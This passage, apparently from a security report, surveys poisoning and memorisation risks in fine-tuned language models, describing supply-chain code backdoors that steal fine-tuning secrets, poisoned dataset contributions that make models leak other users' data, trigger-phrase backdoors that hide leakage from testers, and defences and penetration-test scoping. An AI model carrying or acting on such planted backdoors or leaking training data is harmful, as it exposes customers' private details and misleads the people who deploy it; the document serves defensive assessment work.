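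Attackers can also tamper with the program code that comes with a model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovered over 98% of the targeted secrets in the main Llama-3.2 experiments, even though the victim trained only a LoRA adapter on an isolated machine. The protection that adapters gave in the Mitsubishi experiments therefore doesn't extend to malicious code.

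### A contributor to a shared dataset

Furukawa and Oprea's attack, published in September 2026, assumes a much weaker attacker. The base model is clean, and the attacker only adds examples to a crowdsourced dataset and later queries the finished model. The attacker knows the subject of the dataset but not which base model the company uses, and sees only the text of the model's answers. The poisoned examples look like ordinary contributions but make the model more likely to reproduce training questions, including those contributed by other people.

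The researchers added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones, trained for three passes and sent an average of 100 queries for each topic on a prepared list. They counted how many of the other contributors' questions came back nearly word for word:

| Model | Maths dataset, clean → poisoned | Maths and coding dataset, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% → 6.48% | 1.19% → 1.28% |
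| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31% → 2.77% | 1.90% → 6.07% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.85% → 4.47% | 1.21% → 5.53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38% → 8.44% | 1.84% → 2.59% |

All eight rates rose, but the increase ranged from 8% to more than fourfold, and no model was consistently the most vulnerable. For Qwen2.5-14B on maths, the number of recovered questions rose from about 120 to about 425. With ten times as many queries, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset rose to 19.3%.

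As with ordinary backdoors, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In two of these combinations, the team kept the 100 poisoned examples and varied the number of clean examples from 2,500 to 10,000, and the recovery rates barely changed. In some cases, 50 poisoned examples worked as well as 100. The team also tried four filtering methods, none of which found more than 40% of the poisoned examples.

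The recovered text was maths and coding questions, and the test allowed 20% to 25% of a question to differ, so the result is weak evidence of whether a phone number would come out intact. Some of the increase may also be due to good guessing. On the finance dataset, poisoning lowered recovery from both Qwen models but raised it from Llama and Mistral.

Which text the training loss covered made the biggest difference. When it covered only the answers, poisoning changed the recovery rate by at most half a percentage point, and in one of four cases the rate fell. This comparison also helps answer whether leaving inputs out of the loss protects them, which the hospital-letter experiments left open. Without any poison, leaving them out cut the recovery of questions by 35% to 68%. The rates were still higher than the base models', so some leakage probably remains, though a fine-tuned model may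 also be better at guessing what such questions look like.

Contributors who control only their side of a conversation can do less. When the provider's own chatbot wrote the replies, the recovery rate for Qwen2.5-14B on maths fell from 8.44% to 3.49%. The router company's customers can do even less, because a human agent answers them and is unlikely to write the kind of reply the attack needs.

A partner who contributes a large part of the training data has more influence. Tramèr and colleagues considered two hospitals training a model together and tested this scenario with an image classifier. One party supplied half of the data and poisoned its entire half. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of the other party's images that it could identify rose from 9% to 16%. The gain was modest, but it applied to the other party's whole dataset and did not require choosing targets beforehand.

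*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger effect on chosen secrets. Ten participants used federated learning, in which each trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. One was malicious and targeted 100 secrets, such as card numbers, held by the others. After normal training, the models assigned a probability above one half to at most 7% of these secrets. With the malicious participant, that share was 83% to 100% across nine models, the largest of which was Llama-2 13B.

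This attacker knew the format of the records and the words before each secret, and controlled their own part of the training. The participants also made 10 passes over their data in each of 80 rounds, so the model could train on a record 800 times, compared with three times in the crowdsourcing experiment. When the team tried poisoning through data alone, with 100 examples for each secret, it reports success rates of up to 86% with 20 passes.

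### Which companies should worry?

A company that tunes through a vendor's interface is unlikely to receive a tampered base model. The vendor can already read the uploaded dataset, so the attacker would have to be an outsider who had broken into the vendor's systems. Poisoned data from a contributor is more plausible, because closed weights don't prevent it. But a contractor who cleans all the tickets has already seen them, and would gain from poisoning them only if the company added records from elsewhere. None of these experiments attacked a model tuned through a commercial service, and a customer may be unable to check whether the vendor computes the training loss on inputs as well as outputs.

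A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model has more reason to worry about tampering with the base model. Wen and colleagues consider this attack more realistic than poisoning the fine-tuning data, because companies curate that data and would probably remove mislabelled examples. Furukawa and Oprea answer that companies can get base models from trusted sources, and their filtering results suggest that curation is weaker than Wen and colleagues assume. Each argument seems right for some companies, since the risk is low for weights that come directly from a well-known developer and much higher for a stranger's modified copy. Custom code adds to the risk, and Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, need it to run. In either case, the attacker must later be able to query the tuned model, which is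 easy with a public support assistant and hard with an internal tool.

Companies that pool data are the most exposed. A partner has a legitimate reason to contribute thousands of records, usually knows what the other partners' records look like and can often use the finished model. Contracts may deter a partner from cheating, but they won't stop an intruder who has taken over that partner's systems.

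### Why a clean test copy can mislead

A company that runs its canary tests on a separate model can miss tampering in the production model. This can happen if the test model starts from a fresh official download while the production model uses a converted copy from somewhere else, or if the tester leaves out a partner's data.

In the Mitsubishi results with LoRA, the untampered Llama-2 completed none of the 500 personal records, so a tester would conclude with 95% confidence that the hit rate was below about $3/500 = 0.6\%$. The tampered model completed five, or 1%. The tester's limit, though correct for the clean model, was therefore too low for the model that customers would have used.

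A leak test should therefore use the same base-model files, model code, outside contributions and training settings as the production run. It is also useful to train a control model from a trusted download, or without one partner's records. If the production model leaks clearly more than the control, the company has a reason to investigate.

Testing the tampered model may not reveal the leak. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, an attacker who used the backdoor's private trigger phrase recovered 35.9% of the fine-tuning queries. An ordinary request for training data recovered 6.2%, compared with 4.6% from an untampered model, a difference that a tester could easily attribute to chance. The leak is the planted behaviour, so finding it is as hard as finding any other backdoor with an unknown trigger, although a scanner that looks for memorised poisoned data might help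 if the tester has the model's weights.

Canaries can also miss tampering that increases leakage of only one kind of record, such as card numbers. At least some canaries should therefore have the same format and surrounding text as the company's most sensitive records.

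## What reduces both risks, and what does it cost?

Few measures reduce both risks. Most measures that researchers have tested limit memorisation but leave a planted behaviour in place. A model memorises best what it sees many times, whereas 50 to 100 different examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

| Measure | Effect on memorisation | Effect on poisoning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Strong for repeated secrets | Removes only copied poison | Little |
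| Replacing personal data | Misses unusual identifying details | Almost none | Some lost detail |
| Rewriting records with a model | Strong with the right instruction | Uncertain | A model call per record, altered facts |
| Leaving out unneeded data | Complete for what is left out | Complete for what is left out | Staff time, narrower training |
| Fewer passes | Roughly halves it | Weak, since one pass can plant a backdoor | Lower task performance |
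| Adapters | Varies greatly with the test | None | Little |
| Differential privacy | Strong in most tests | No useful guarantee against a group of records | Lower quality, slower training |
| Output filters | Hide it | Hide known behaviours | Blocked honest answers |
| Quantisation | Strong in small models | Untested | Small loss of quality |
| Unlearning | Can be undone | Weak if some poison is unknown | Some lost accuracy |
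| Retraining on trusted data | Complete for removed records | Complete if no poison remains | A new training run, lost data |

### Changing the data

Removing duplicates is the cheapest measure. Software compares the records and keeps one of each set of copies. This works because models reproduce repeated details far more often than details that appear once, as Noor and colleagues found. Near-copies also need removing, because a model can memorise a text from approximate repeats, according to research cited in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026). The router company should therefore treat two delivery confirmations that differ only in the date as duplicates.

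This would also remove most copies of an altered reply that the contractor pasted into 100 tickets. But if the contractor worded each reply differently, all 100 would stay in the dataset.

Scrubbing replaces personal data, such as names and phone numbers, with placeholders or invented values. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 5,000 synthetic patient records. They added 100 canaries, each an invented patient's record ending with an invented medicine such as "Mabsartinib". Each canary appeared 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, with 20 canaries at each count. They then trained adapters for Qwen3.5-4B-Base and gpt-oss-20b and measured the probability each model assigned to the medicine's name, given either the start of the record or a question about the patient.

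Models trained on records scrubbed with OpenAI's Privacy Filter learned the repeated medicines about as well as models trained on the original records, because the filter is designed to remove names, addresses and similar identifiers, not medicines. Scrubbing may still protect the details it does remove. If the filter removed the patient's name, the model memorised a rare medicine with no name attached. But a rare medicine can still identify a patient to someone who knows them, just as "the yellow house behind the fire station" can identify a router customer.

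Replacing identifiers with pseudonyms can still reduce their exposure. In *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) cite their companion study of security-scan records, in which pseudonyms cut the exposure of identifiers by 40% to 61%. Scrubbing identifiers does almost nothing to prevent poisoning, because a poisoned reply that discourages refunds works just as well without the customer's name.

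### Synthetic data

A company can also have a language model rewrite every record and then train on the rewritten versions. Zhao and colleagues compared two instructions for the rewriting. The first was to paraphrase the record while preserving every medical fact. In the paper's example, the result still contained the patient's name, birth date, address and invented medicine. The second was to replace any rare or distinctive detail with a plausible fictional one, and the model changed all four.

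With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the second instruction kept leakage low even for canaries that appeared 64 times. Models tuned on the rewrites predicted unseen records almost as well as models tuned on the originals. This kind of rewriting had the best balance of privacy and usefulness of all the methods in the study. Stronger rewriting models generally protected privacy better, but neither more reasoning effort nor summarising each record first consistently helped. Training once on five different rewrites was no better than training five times on one.

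These results come from a single random seed. Rewriting also gives no formal guarantee, so a rewriter may still miss a revealing detail in some records. Zhao and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6 to score the rewritten data before training. Its privacy scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured leakage, so a company could use them to compare rewriters. Its quality scores correlated negatively with the tuned models' performance (−0.64), so choosing a rewriter by those scores would be a mistake.

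Rewriting can introduce false information. In the paper's example, the rewriter replaced Mabsartinib with imatinib, a real leukaemia drug, in the record of a patient whose listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay. A rewriter could similarly replace a rare error code in a router ticket, and the assistant would then learn the wrong fix. If the company rents the rewriting model, the vendor also receives the original tickets.

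Another approach is to fine-tune a model on the private data and have it write new records from scratch. These records can still leak private data, as Mitchell and colleagues found by training a second model on their synthetic emails. This test detected much more leakage than a simpler one based on word pairs in the emails, so searching for copied text is not enough to show that a synthetic dataset is safe.

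Neither approach reliably defends against poisoning. If a poisoned reply discourages refunds, a faithful paraphrase will too, although rewriting might remove a trigger that is an odd string of characters.

### Leaving data out

A company can avoid much of this work by not training on data that the task doesn't need. Delivery confirmations contain addresses but nothing about fixing routers, and the assistant can look up a delivery in a database when a customer asks. Fine-tuning can't make a model memorise an address that isn't in the dataset, though the base model may have memorised it already.

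Leaving out unneeded tickets also reduces the risk of poisoning. If the assistant can answer refund questions from a written policy, the company can drop every refund ticket, including any that the contractor altered. The assistant then won't be trained on refund conversations, and someone has to decide which kinds of ticket to keep.

### Fewer passes

Stopping training earlier gives a model fewer chances to memorise each record. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) trained all the weights of several open models on up to 5,000 examples, for up to eight passes. After each pass, they gave the model 12 to 20 tokens of a training example and checked whether it produced the next 20 exactly. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few passes, often before the model had reached its best performance on the task.

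They therefore looked for an earlier warning. They measured how many four- to six-token sequences from the correct continuation appeared anywhere in the model's output, and stopped training when the average passed 20%. They also tried a penalty during training, which discouraged the model from becoming much more confident about such sequences than the base model was. The figures in brackets are points of task performance lost:

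| Model | Memorised without either measure | With early stopping | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.2% | 5.5% (7.4) | 3.7% (5.3) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.0% | 8.1% (8.7) | 5.4% (4.5) |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.7% | 11.6% (7.9) | 7.4% (5.0) |

Slack and Al Moubayed consider the loss from early stopping small, but seven to nine points could be serious for a support assistant. The penalty worked better on both counts, though it requires running the base model alongside the one being trained.

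A third method, Goldfish loss, leaves a fixed selection of tokens out of the training loss. It did almost as well as the penalty in these tests but protected the invented medicines poorly in Zhao and colleagues' study. This is probably because a medicine's name has only a few tokens to protect, whereas one wrong token is enough to spoil a 20-token match.

### Do adapters protect the data?

In some tests, LoRA adapters almost eliminated copying. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on research papers, had each model write 1,000 samples without a prompt from the data, and checked the samples with a plagiarism detector. When each paper appeared 20 times in the training data, the rate of paraphrased copying exceeded 50% after full fine-tuning but stayed close to zero with LoRA. Full fine-tuning produced slightly better text.

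Adapters gave much less protection in a test where the attacker knew how a record began. Kapelinski and Kreutz gave Llama-3.2-1B the opening of each planted email, and it recited the secret in 26.6% of cases after full fine-tuning and 25.7% after LoRA. Noor and colleagues also tested models with adapters, and several recited most of the details that appeared often. An adapter seems to protect against someone who collects whatever the model writes, but not against someone who has part of a customer's record. Wang and Li also used the same high learning rate for both methods, which may have made full fine-tuning look worse than it would in normal use.

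*Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2025) compared adapter methods by using an existing extraction attack on three language models and two datasets, with three to five random seeds. Models fine-tuned with adapters leaked less than those fine-tuned the standard way and remained reasonably useful, but some design choices unexpectedly increased memorisation. Adding weak differential privacy stopped the extraction attack without greatly reducing the models' usefulness.

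None of this protects against poisoning, since 50 poisoned examples were almost always enough to plant a backdoor in an adapter.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy expresses its limit on any one record's influence as a formula. Let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one record, $M$ a training procedure that includes some randomness, and $S$ any set of possible trained models. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

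$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Adding or removing one customer's ticket can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy.

If a ticket contains a random six-digit code, an attacker with one guess and no help from the model has a one in a million chance of guessing it. The table shows how far training on the ticket could raise that chance. It also shows the highest chance of correctly judging whether the ticket was in the training data, starting from even odds. $\delta$ is zero in both columns; a typical $\delta$ of 0.00001 would add at most one in 100,000 to the chance of guessing the code.

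| $\varepsilon$ | Largest multiplier | Guessing the code | Judging membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 in 905,000 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 in 368,000 | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 1 in 335 | 99.97% |

These are worst-case limits, and actual attacks usually fall well short of them. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, 2026) proves that the protection also depends on how easy the secret is to guess. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the guarantee gives some protection to a random code but almost none to a detail with ten equally likely values, such as which of ten routers a customer owns.

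### How clipping and noise work

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes how each training step uses the data:

1. Choose a batch of records at random.
2. Calculate a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record, which is the direction in which that record would move the weights.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit $C$, using $\tilde g_i = g_i \cdot \min(1, C/\lVert g_i \rVert)$.
4. Add up the shortened gradients, add random noise, and divide by the batch size $B$:

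$$\bar g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \tilde g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

5. Update the weights with $\bar g$ and add this step to a running total of the privacy used.

Suppose an unusual ticket has a gradient of length 5 and the clipping limit is 1. Clipping cuts the ticket's influence to a fifth, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether the ticket was in the training data. More noise gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ but a less accurate model.

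Calculating a gradient for every record also takes extra time and memory. *Efficient and Private* (2024) suggests that adapters can ease both problems. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained weights. For the matrix in the LoRA example, an adapter reduces that length by a factor of about 11.

### Is weak differential privacy enough?

The finding of Hong and colleagues that weak differential privacy is enough seems to conflict with Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, who recommend an $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. They ran a strong membership-inference attack on Pythia 1B after fine-tuning it with different levels of protection. The average AUC was as follows:

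| Fine-tuning data and method | No protection | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the pretraining data, LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Unlike the pretraining data, all weights | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Like the pretraining data, LoRA | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Like the pretraining data, all weights | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

At $\varepsilon = 8$, the attack was still clearly better than guessing. But it used a second model trained the same way on other records from the same dataset, and few outsiders could build such a model. When the attacker had only the public base model for comparison, the average AUC at $\varepsilon = 8$ was between 0.51 and 0.55.

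The AUC of 0.75 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ also looks too high. If the records were split at random, the privacy guarantee would limit the AUC to about 0.55. Something other than leakage must have contributed, perhaps a difference between the two groups of records or choosing the best attack settings after seeing the results. The same problem could have raised the results at $\varepsilon = 8$.

The two studies disagree mostly because they emphasise different attacks. Weak protection can stop extraction while still letting an attacker tell whether a record was in the training data, which may be acceptable for the router company but not for a debt charity. Marek and colleagues also warn of extraction at $\varepsilon = 8$, although models fine-tuned with LoRA resisted it in their tests even without differential privacy.

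Repeated records weaken the guarantee, because the formula covers a change of only one record. The usual rule multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the number of copies, so a record that appears four times at $\varepsilon = 2$ gets the same guarantee as a single record at $\varepsilon = 8$. Che shows that this rule overstates the worst case for one measure of memorisation, but removing duplicates first is still worthwhile.

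DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$ protected even the canaries that Zhao and colleagues repeated 64 times, but it made the models less capable than most of the other methods did. Both effects may come partly from less training. The ordinary runs took about 3,670 steps over two passes with batches of 4, while DP-SGD used batches of about 512, which would mean only 29 steps. Kapelinski and Kreutz report that in their study of security-scan records, fewer updates accounted for most of the reduction in memorisation that differential privacy seemed to provide.

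A company that tunes a closed model may not be able to use differentially private tuning because, according to Marek and colleagues, the vendors' interfaces do not offer it.

The guarantee does little against poisoning, because an attacker with 100 altered tickets controls 100 records. Clipping and noise might still weaken a backdoor, but none of these studies tested that. *P2P* (2025) proposes a defence against poisoning, but not memorisation, in which the developer plants a controlled backdoor to steer the model's predictions away from the attacker's.

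### Output filters

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks or edits anything that looks sensitive. It is quick to add and works on a model that the company can't retrain. Filters recognise structured details such as card numbers well, but Kapelinski and Kreutz point out that they miss rare names and internal project codes. A strict filter may also block the company's own helpline number.

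Filtering a model's output leaves the memorised text in its weights, so the text can still leak if someone rewords it, gets around the filter or obtains the model. A filter could also stop replies that discourage refunds, but only if the company already knows to look for them.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it smaller and faster. In a 4-bit format, each weight in a small block is rounded to one of 16 values. This rounding slightly changes the model's outputs, and Kapelinski and Kreutz found in September 2026 that it can corrupt memorised text in those outputs.

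They planted 100 canaries among 3,000 real emails from the energy company Enron. Each canary was an invented business email with a random reference number. A quarter of them appeared 3 times, and the others 10, 30 or 100 times. After five passes, the researchers gave the model the opening of each canary and counted a leak if it produced the first ten characters of the continuation. They compared the 16-bit model with two common 4-bit formats:

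| Model and training method | 16-bit | Q4_K_M | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, all weights | 26.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 30% | 24% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA at ten times the learning rate | 30% | 25% | 7% |

Unlike Q4_K_M, AWQ runs sample text through the model before rounding and protects the weights that this text uses most. GPTQ, which also uses sample text, stopped every leak in the 1B model too. Changing the sample text made no difference, even when it consisted entirely of canaries.

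The proposed explanation depends on how far the model's first choice of token is ahead of its second. If $m$ is that lead, and rounding changes the two scores by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the model switches to the second token when

$$d_2 - d_1 > m.$$

In the canaries' standard wording, the 1B model's most likely token had a probability of 0.9999, so AWQ's rounding had almost no effect. At the start of a memorised secret, that probability averaged only 0.71, and AWQ changed the chosen token 78% of the time, when a single wrong token makes a reference number incorrect.

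AWQ reduced performance only slightly in the larger models. It raised perplexity on unseen emails by 12% in the 1B model, 2% in the 3B model and 0.2% in the 7B model. The 1B model also lost about two points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for an everyday scene.

Protection weakened as models grew, and the fully tuned 3B and 7B results each come from one run. The complete protection with LoRA also depended on a low learning rate. At the higher rate, which Zhao and colleagues and Wang and Li both used for their adapters, Q4_K_M leaked almost as much as the 16-bit model. Before quantisation, real personal details already leaked less than canaries. The 16-bit 7B model produced 10% of the details from its training emails and 5% of similar details from emails outside its training data, compared with 4% and 3% after AWQ. With 100 details in each group, these differences amount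 to only a few details.

Anyone with the 16-bit file can still extract the secrets, so the company has to protect or delete it. The study didn't test backdoors, but the same reasoning suggests that rounding would not remove a planted behaviour that a model has learned with high confidence.

### Further training and unlearning

*A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes further training on clean data as an effective way to remove backdoors. However, in the experiments on language-model agents, it often failed to remove them completely. Further training also does not reliably erase memorised text. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1B on other data and found that it kept most of what it had memorised in pretraining.

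Unlearning edits a finished model to remove the influence of particular records. Ideally, the result would match a model retrained without them, according to *Delta-Influence* (2024). But the edits are often small, and quantisation, which compresses a model by rounding its weights, can undo them. Suppose the 4-bit values are 0.01 apart, and a weight is 0.512 after the model memorises an address and 0.509 after unlearning. Both round to 0.51, so unlearning doesn't change the compressed weight. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite earlier work in which 4-bit rounding restored unlearned text. Rounding can therefore hide secrets after ordinary fine-tuning but bring them back after unlearning, so a company should test the exact version it will release.

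Standard audits based on a model's loss can miss memorised data. Che describes a model that passed these audits but recited a secret verbatim after a single prompt. A company that has tried to remove a customer's address from a model should therefore test whether prompts can extract it, as well as checking a membership score.

Poison is harder to unlearn than a customer's record because the company rarely knows every poisoned example. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a method for unlearning poison when only some of it is known. It reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it built on, but these tests used image classifiers.

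### Retraining from a trusted version

Retraining from the base model without a customer's record removes everything the model learned from that record. The router company would need one more fine-tuning run on 20,000 tickets, which costs far less than pretraining. The company would also have to delete the old model and any compressed copies.

Schoepf and Foster warn that retraining works less well when the company has found only some of the poisoned examples. If the contractor altered 150 tickets and the company finds 60, the remaining 90 could be enough to plant the same behaviour again. The company can avoid this problem by retraining on a copy of the dataset saved before the contractor started, because nobody then has to identify each altered ticket. It loses the unaltered tickets added since then, unless it can check them or collect them again from the original support system. If the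 backdoor or the leaked address came from the base model, the company needs a different base model.

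## When should an assessment reach into the training data?

An assessment should cover the training data whenever the organisation has fine-tuned the model. Its depth should depend on who could change the data and how much harm a leak would do. In a penetration test, hired testers attack a system with its owner's permission, and they examine only what the scope lists. If the router company's scope lists only the assistant's chat window, the testers won't examine the 20,000 tickets.

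### Why fine-tuning widens the scope

Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), an audit firm's article that the Cloud Security Alliance republished, gives different advice for each way of obtaining a model:

| How the organisation got its model | What needs attention |
|---|---|
| It calls a vendor's model through an interface (API) | Access keys, handling of the model's output, logging, unexpected bills |
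| It hosts an open model itself | Protection of the model from unauthorised access and exploitation |
| It fine-tuned or trained a model | The training data, data leakage, attacks on that model's particular weaknesses |

The advice on fine-tuned models is three lines long and leaves the method to the testers. Schellman also tells clients to start from the worst that could happen to them. For the router company, that might be a stranger extracting customers' addresses or the assistant talking customers out of refunds, and the testers would examine different tickets for each.

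*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US non-profit MITRE, gives a reason for treating fine-tuned models differently. A model that handles sensitive information without changing can't leak that information later as a result. But if the model changes afterwards, assessors have to assume that it now contains the information and protect the model accordingly.

They state this rule for models that run locally. A company that rents a model can't see whether the weights change, so even the narrow scope needs to include one question about training data, which is whether the contract lets the vendor train on the company's prompts.

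The rented model may still contain poison or memorised text from pretraining, but the customer can't inspect or correct that data. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* recommends obtaining the provider's audit report, looking for gaps that matter to the customer's use, and raising them with the provider. It also bases the scope of an assessment on the components, processes and data an organisation is responsible for. The router company becomes responsible for a training dataset when it fine-tunes the model.

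The company could therefore borrow from the advice for auditing model developers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* covers training, validation, deployment and updates, and tells auditors to check for assessments of data provenance and adversarial threats.

The most detailed scoping questions are in *AI pentest scoping playbook*, a blog post by the security practitioner devansh. It lists more than 80, including what data the organisation used for fine-tuning, who curated it, and whether testers may try to poison it. He says a common mistake is to test only the interface of a fine-tuned model, because a company that fine-tuned a model has the training data and the weights. That is true of an open-weight model, but a company that tuned a model through a vendor has only the data, so the scope should record which of these the company holds.

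The experiments on poisoning and memorisation suggest some narrower questions:

- How many records could each supplier or employee add or change? Fifty to a hundred can be enough to plant a simple behaviour.
- Which private details appear many times in similar wording?
- Does the training loss cover the customers' messages or only the replies?
- Where did the base model's files and program code come from?

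### What the frameworks ask for

OWASP (2025) published version 1 of its *AI Testing Guide* on 26 November 2025. It divides tests into four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. OWASP's repository contains 32 tests, and at least six of them concern fine-tuning data:

| Test | Layer | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| APP-03 Sensitive Data Leak | Application | Memorisation |
| MOD-03 Poisoned Training Sets | Model | Poisoning |
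| MOD-04 Membership Inference | Model | Memorisation |
| INF-05 Fine-tuning Poisoning | Infrastructure | Poisoning |
| DAT-01 Training Data Exposure | Data | Confidentiality of the dataset |
| DAT-05 Data Minimization and Consent | Data | Whether the data should be there at all |

A scope limited to the data layer would leave out both poisoning tests, so the router company should name each test it wants.

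The tests are more concrete than a list of risks but still leave a lot open. mastepanoski, in *owasp-ai-testing*, summarises them as instructions for AI agents. (The summary claims 44 tests, although its own numbering adds up to 32.) In this version, the test for poisoned training sets has five steps:

1. Audit the sources of the training data.
2. Try known trigger patterns.
3. Check unusual cases and rare categories.
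4. Compare the model with a clean baseline.
5. Look for statistical anomalies in the data.

The membership-inference test compares training records with unseen ones, and can add shadow models, which imitate the target but have known training data. The leak test prompts the model for names, email addresses and credentials, and checks whether one user's data reaches another.

The summary doesn't specify how many prompts to send, how often to repeat them or what rate counts as a failure. According to mastepanoski, the original tests also include attack inputs, expected responses and advice on fixes. Two firms could still both report that they had run MOD-03 when one had tried 20 well-known triggers and the other had compared every refund reply in the dataset. Only the second would have much chance of finding the contractor's work, because no list of known triggers includes the name of a router.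 The scope should state the number of prompts and the share of the dataset that the testers will examine.

*AI security testing*, from another OWASP project, AI Exchange, separates conventional penetration testing, simulated attacks on the model, and performance validation. It assigns the detection of poisoning to performance validation, which checks a model against examples of its intended behaviour. This is a weak defence against backdoors, which accuracy tests easily miss. The page lists model poisoning among the main threats to test for in predictive models, such as fraud detectors, but not in generative ones. A router company that follows it should add targeted tests for poisoning.

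The page's advice on automation also needs adapting. It recommends pairing each attack with a way to detect success. In its example, the tester requests John's phone number and checks the output for any series of digits. That check would raise many false alarms, so a tester who has the tickets should search for John's actual number.

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a list of controls for an assessor to check. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, the first of which covers the integrity and traceability of training data. Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3, and OWASP recommends Level 2 for systems that face customers or process personal data. The support assistant does both. The requirements are specific enough to verify. One is that labelling tools restrict access and keep audit logs, and such a log could show which replies the contractor edited.

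A company can meet such requirements and still have poisoned data, because the contractor had permission to edit the tickets. AISVS shows whether the company has the right controls, while the *AI Testing Guide* is more useful for finding out whether something has already gone wrong.

Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI for assessors of US government systems, who already work from NIST SP 800-53, a standard catalogue of security controls. The paper identifies which controls matter most for AI and considers them for four parts of a system: its environment, its software platform, the model, and the data used for training and tuning. Every risk must be addressed in at least one of the four. Treating data as a separate part makes it harder to overlook. SAFE-AI also includes more than 30 pages of interview questions and answers, so it is well suited to an assessment based on documents and conversations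 with staff.

### One assistant at three depths

Suppose the router company tuned an open-weight model, so it can share everything from the tickets to the weights. It could commission an assessment at any of three depths:

| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Does the assistant output anything that looks like personal data, and how often? Does it treat refund requests differently for different routers? | Is the person real? Did the detail come from the tickets, the document store or the base model? Is there a trigger that nobody tried? |
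| Queries, documents and interviews | Who could change the tickets? Which kinds of personal data went into training? Which training settings raised the risk? Which triggers are worth trying first? | Do the tickets match the documents? Did anyone alter replies? Has the model memorised a particular record? |
| Full access to data, pipeline and weights | Which replies changed, and when? Whose details does the model reproduce? Did fine-tuning cause the behaviour? | Was the base model's pretraining data poisoned? Does an unknown trigger remain? Will next month's tickets be clean? |

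A tester who compares routers could discover through queries alone that the assistant discourages refunds for the Orion 5. But the tester wouldn't know whether this came from poisoning, an honest mistake or the company's policy. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* notes that tracing a failure to the training data, the weights or the input may take special tools and several teams.

Documents and interviews can narrow the explanations. The tester might learn that the refund policy is the same for every router and that a contractor edited 6,000 replies in the spring. This would make the Orion 5 result suspicious and give the tester a reason to focus on those replies. It wouldn't prove that the contractor tampered with them, since staff can be wrong about what happened to a dataset and an attacker would be unlikely to document the changes.

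With full access, the tester can compare the tickets with a copy from before the spring and find, say, 90 replies that now discourage refunds. The tester can then train a control model with the original replies. If the control treats the Orion 5 like any other router and repeated runs give the same result, the altered replies are the likely cause. This experiment depends on a reproducible training pipeline and a documented chain of custody, both of which OWASP recommends for agents.

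Testing firms already sell work that combines these depths. SecureLayer7's *Training data poisoning* describes three additions for fine-tuned models: scoring each data source by how easily an attacker could reach it, probing for backdoors, and trying to extract memorised text. The firm probes with triggers from past incidents and from the client's own data sources, which could lead it to the Orion 5. It files its findings under OWASP's LLM04, although leaked customer records belong under LLM02.

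The router company should choose full access if an outsider could have changed 50 or more tickets, if the base model came from an unofficial copy, or if a leaked detail could seriously harm a customer. The contractor's edits alone would meet this test. Documents, interviews and some queries may be enough for an internal tool that a trusted team tuned on manuals every employee can already read. Queries alone are usually enough for a rented model that the company hasn't tuned.

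The law may also affect the choice. NVISO notes that Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some used in education and employment, to withstand data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. Demonstrating this for a fine-tuned model would be difficult without examining its training data. A router support assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

### Rules of engagement

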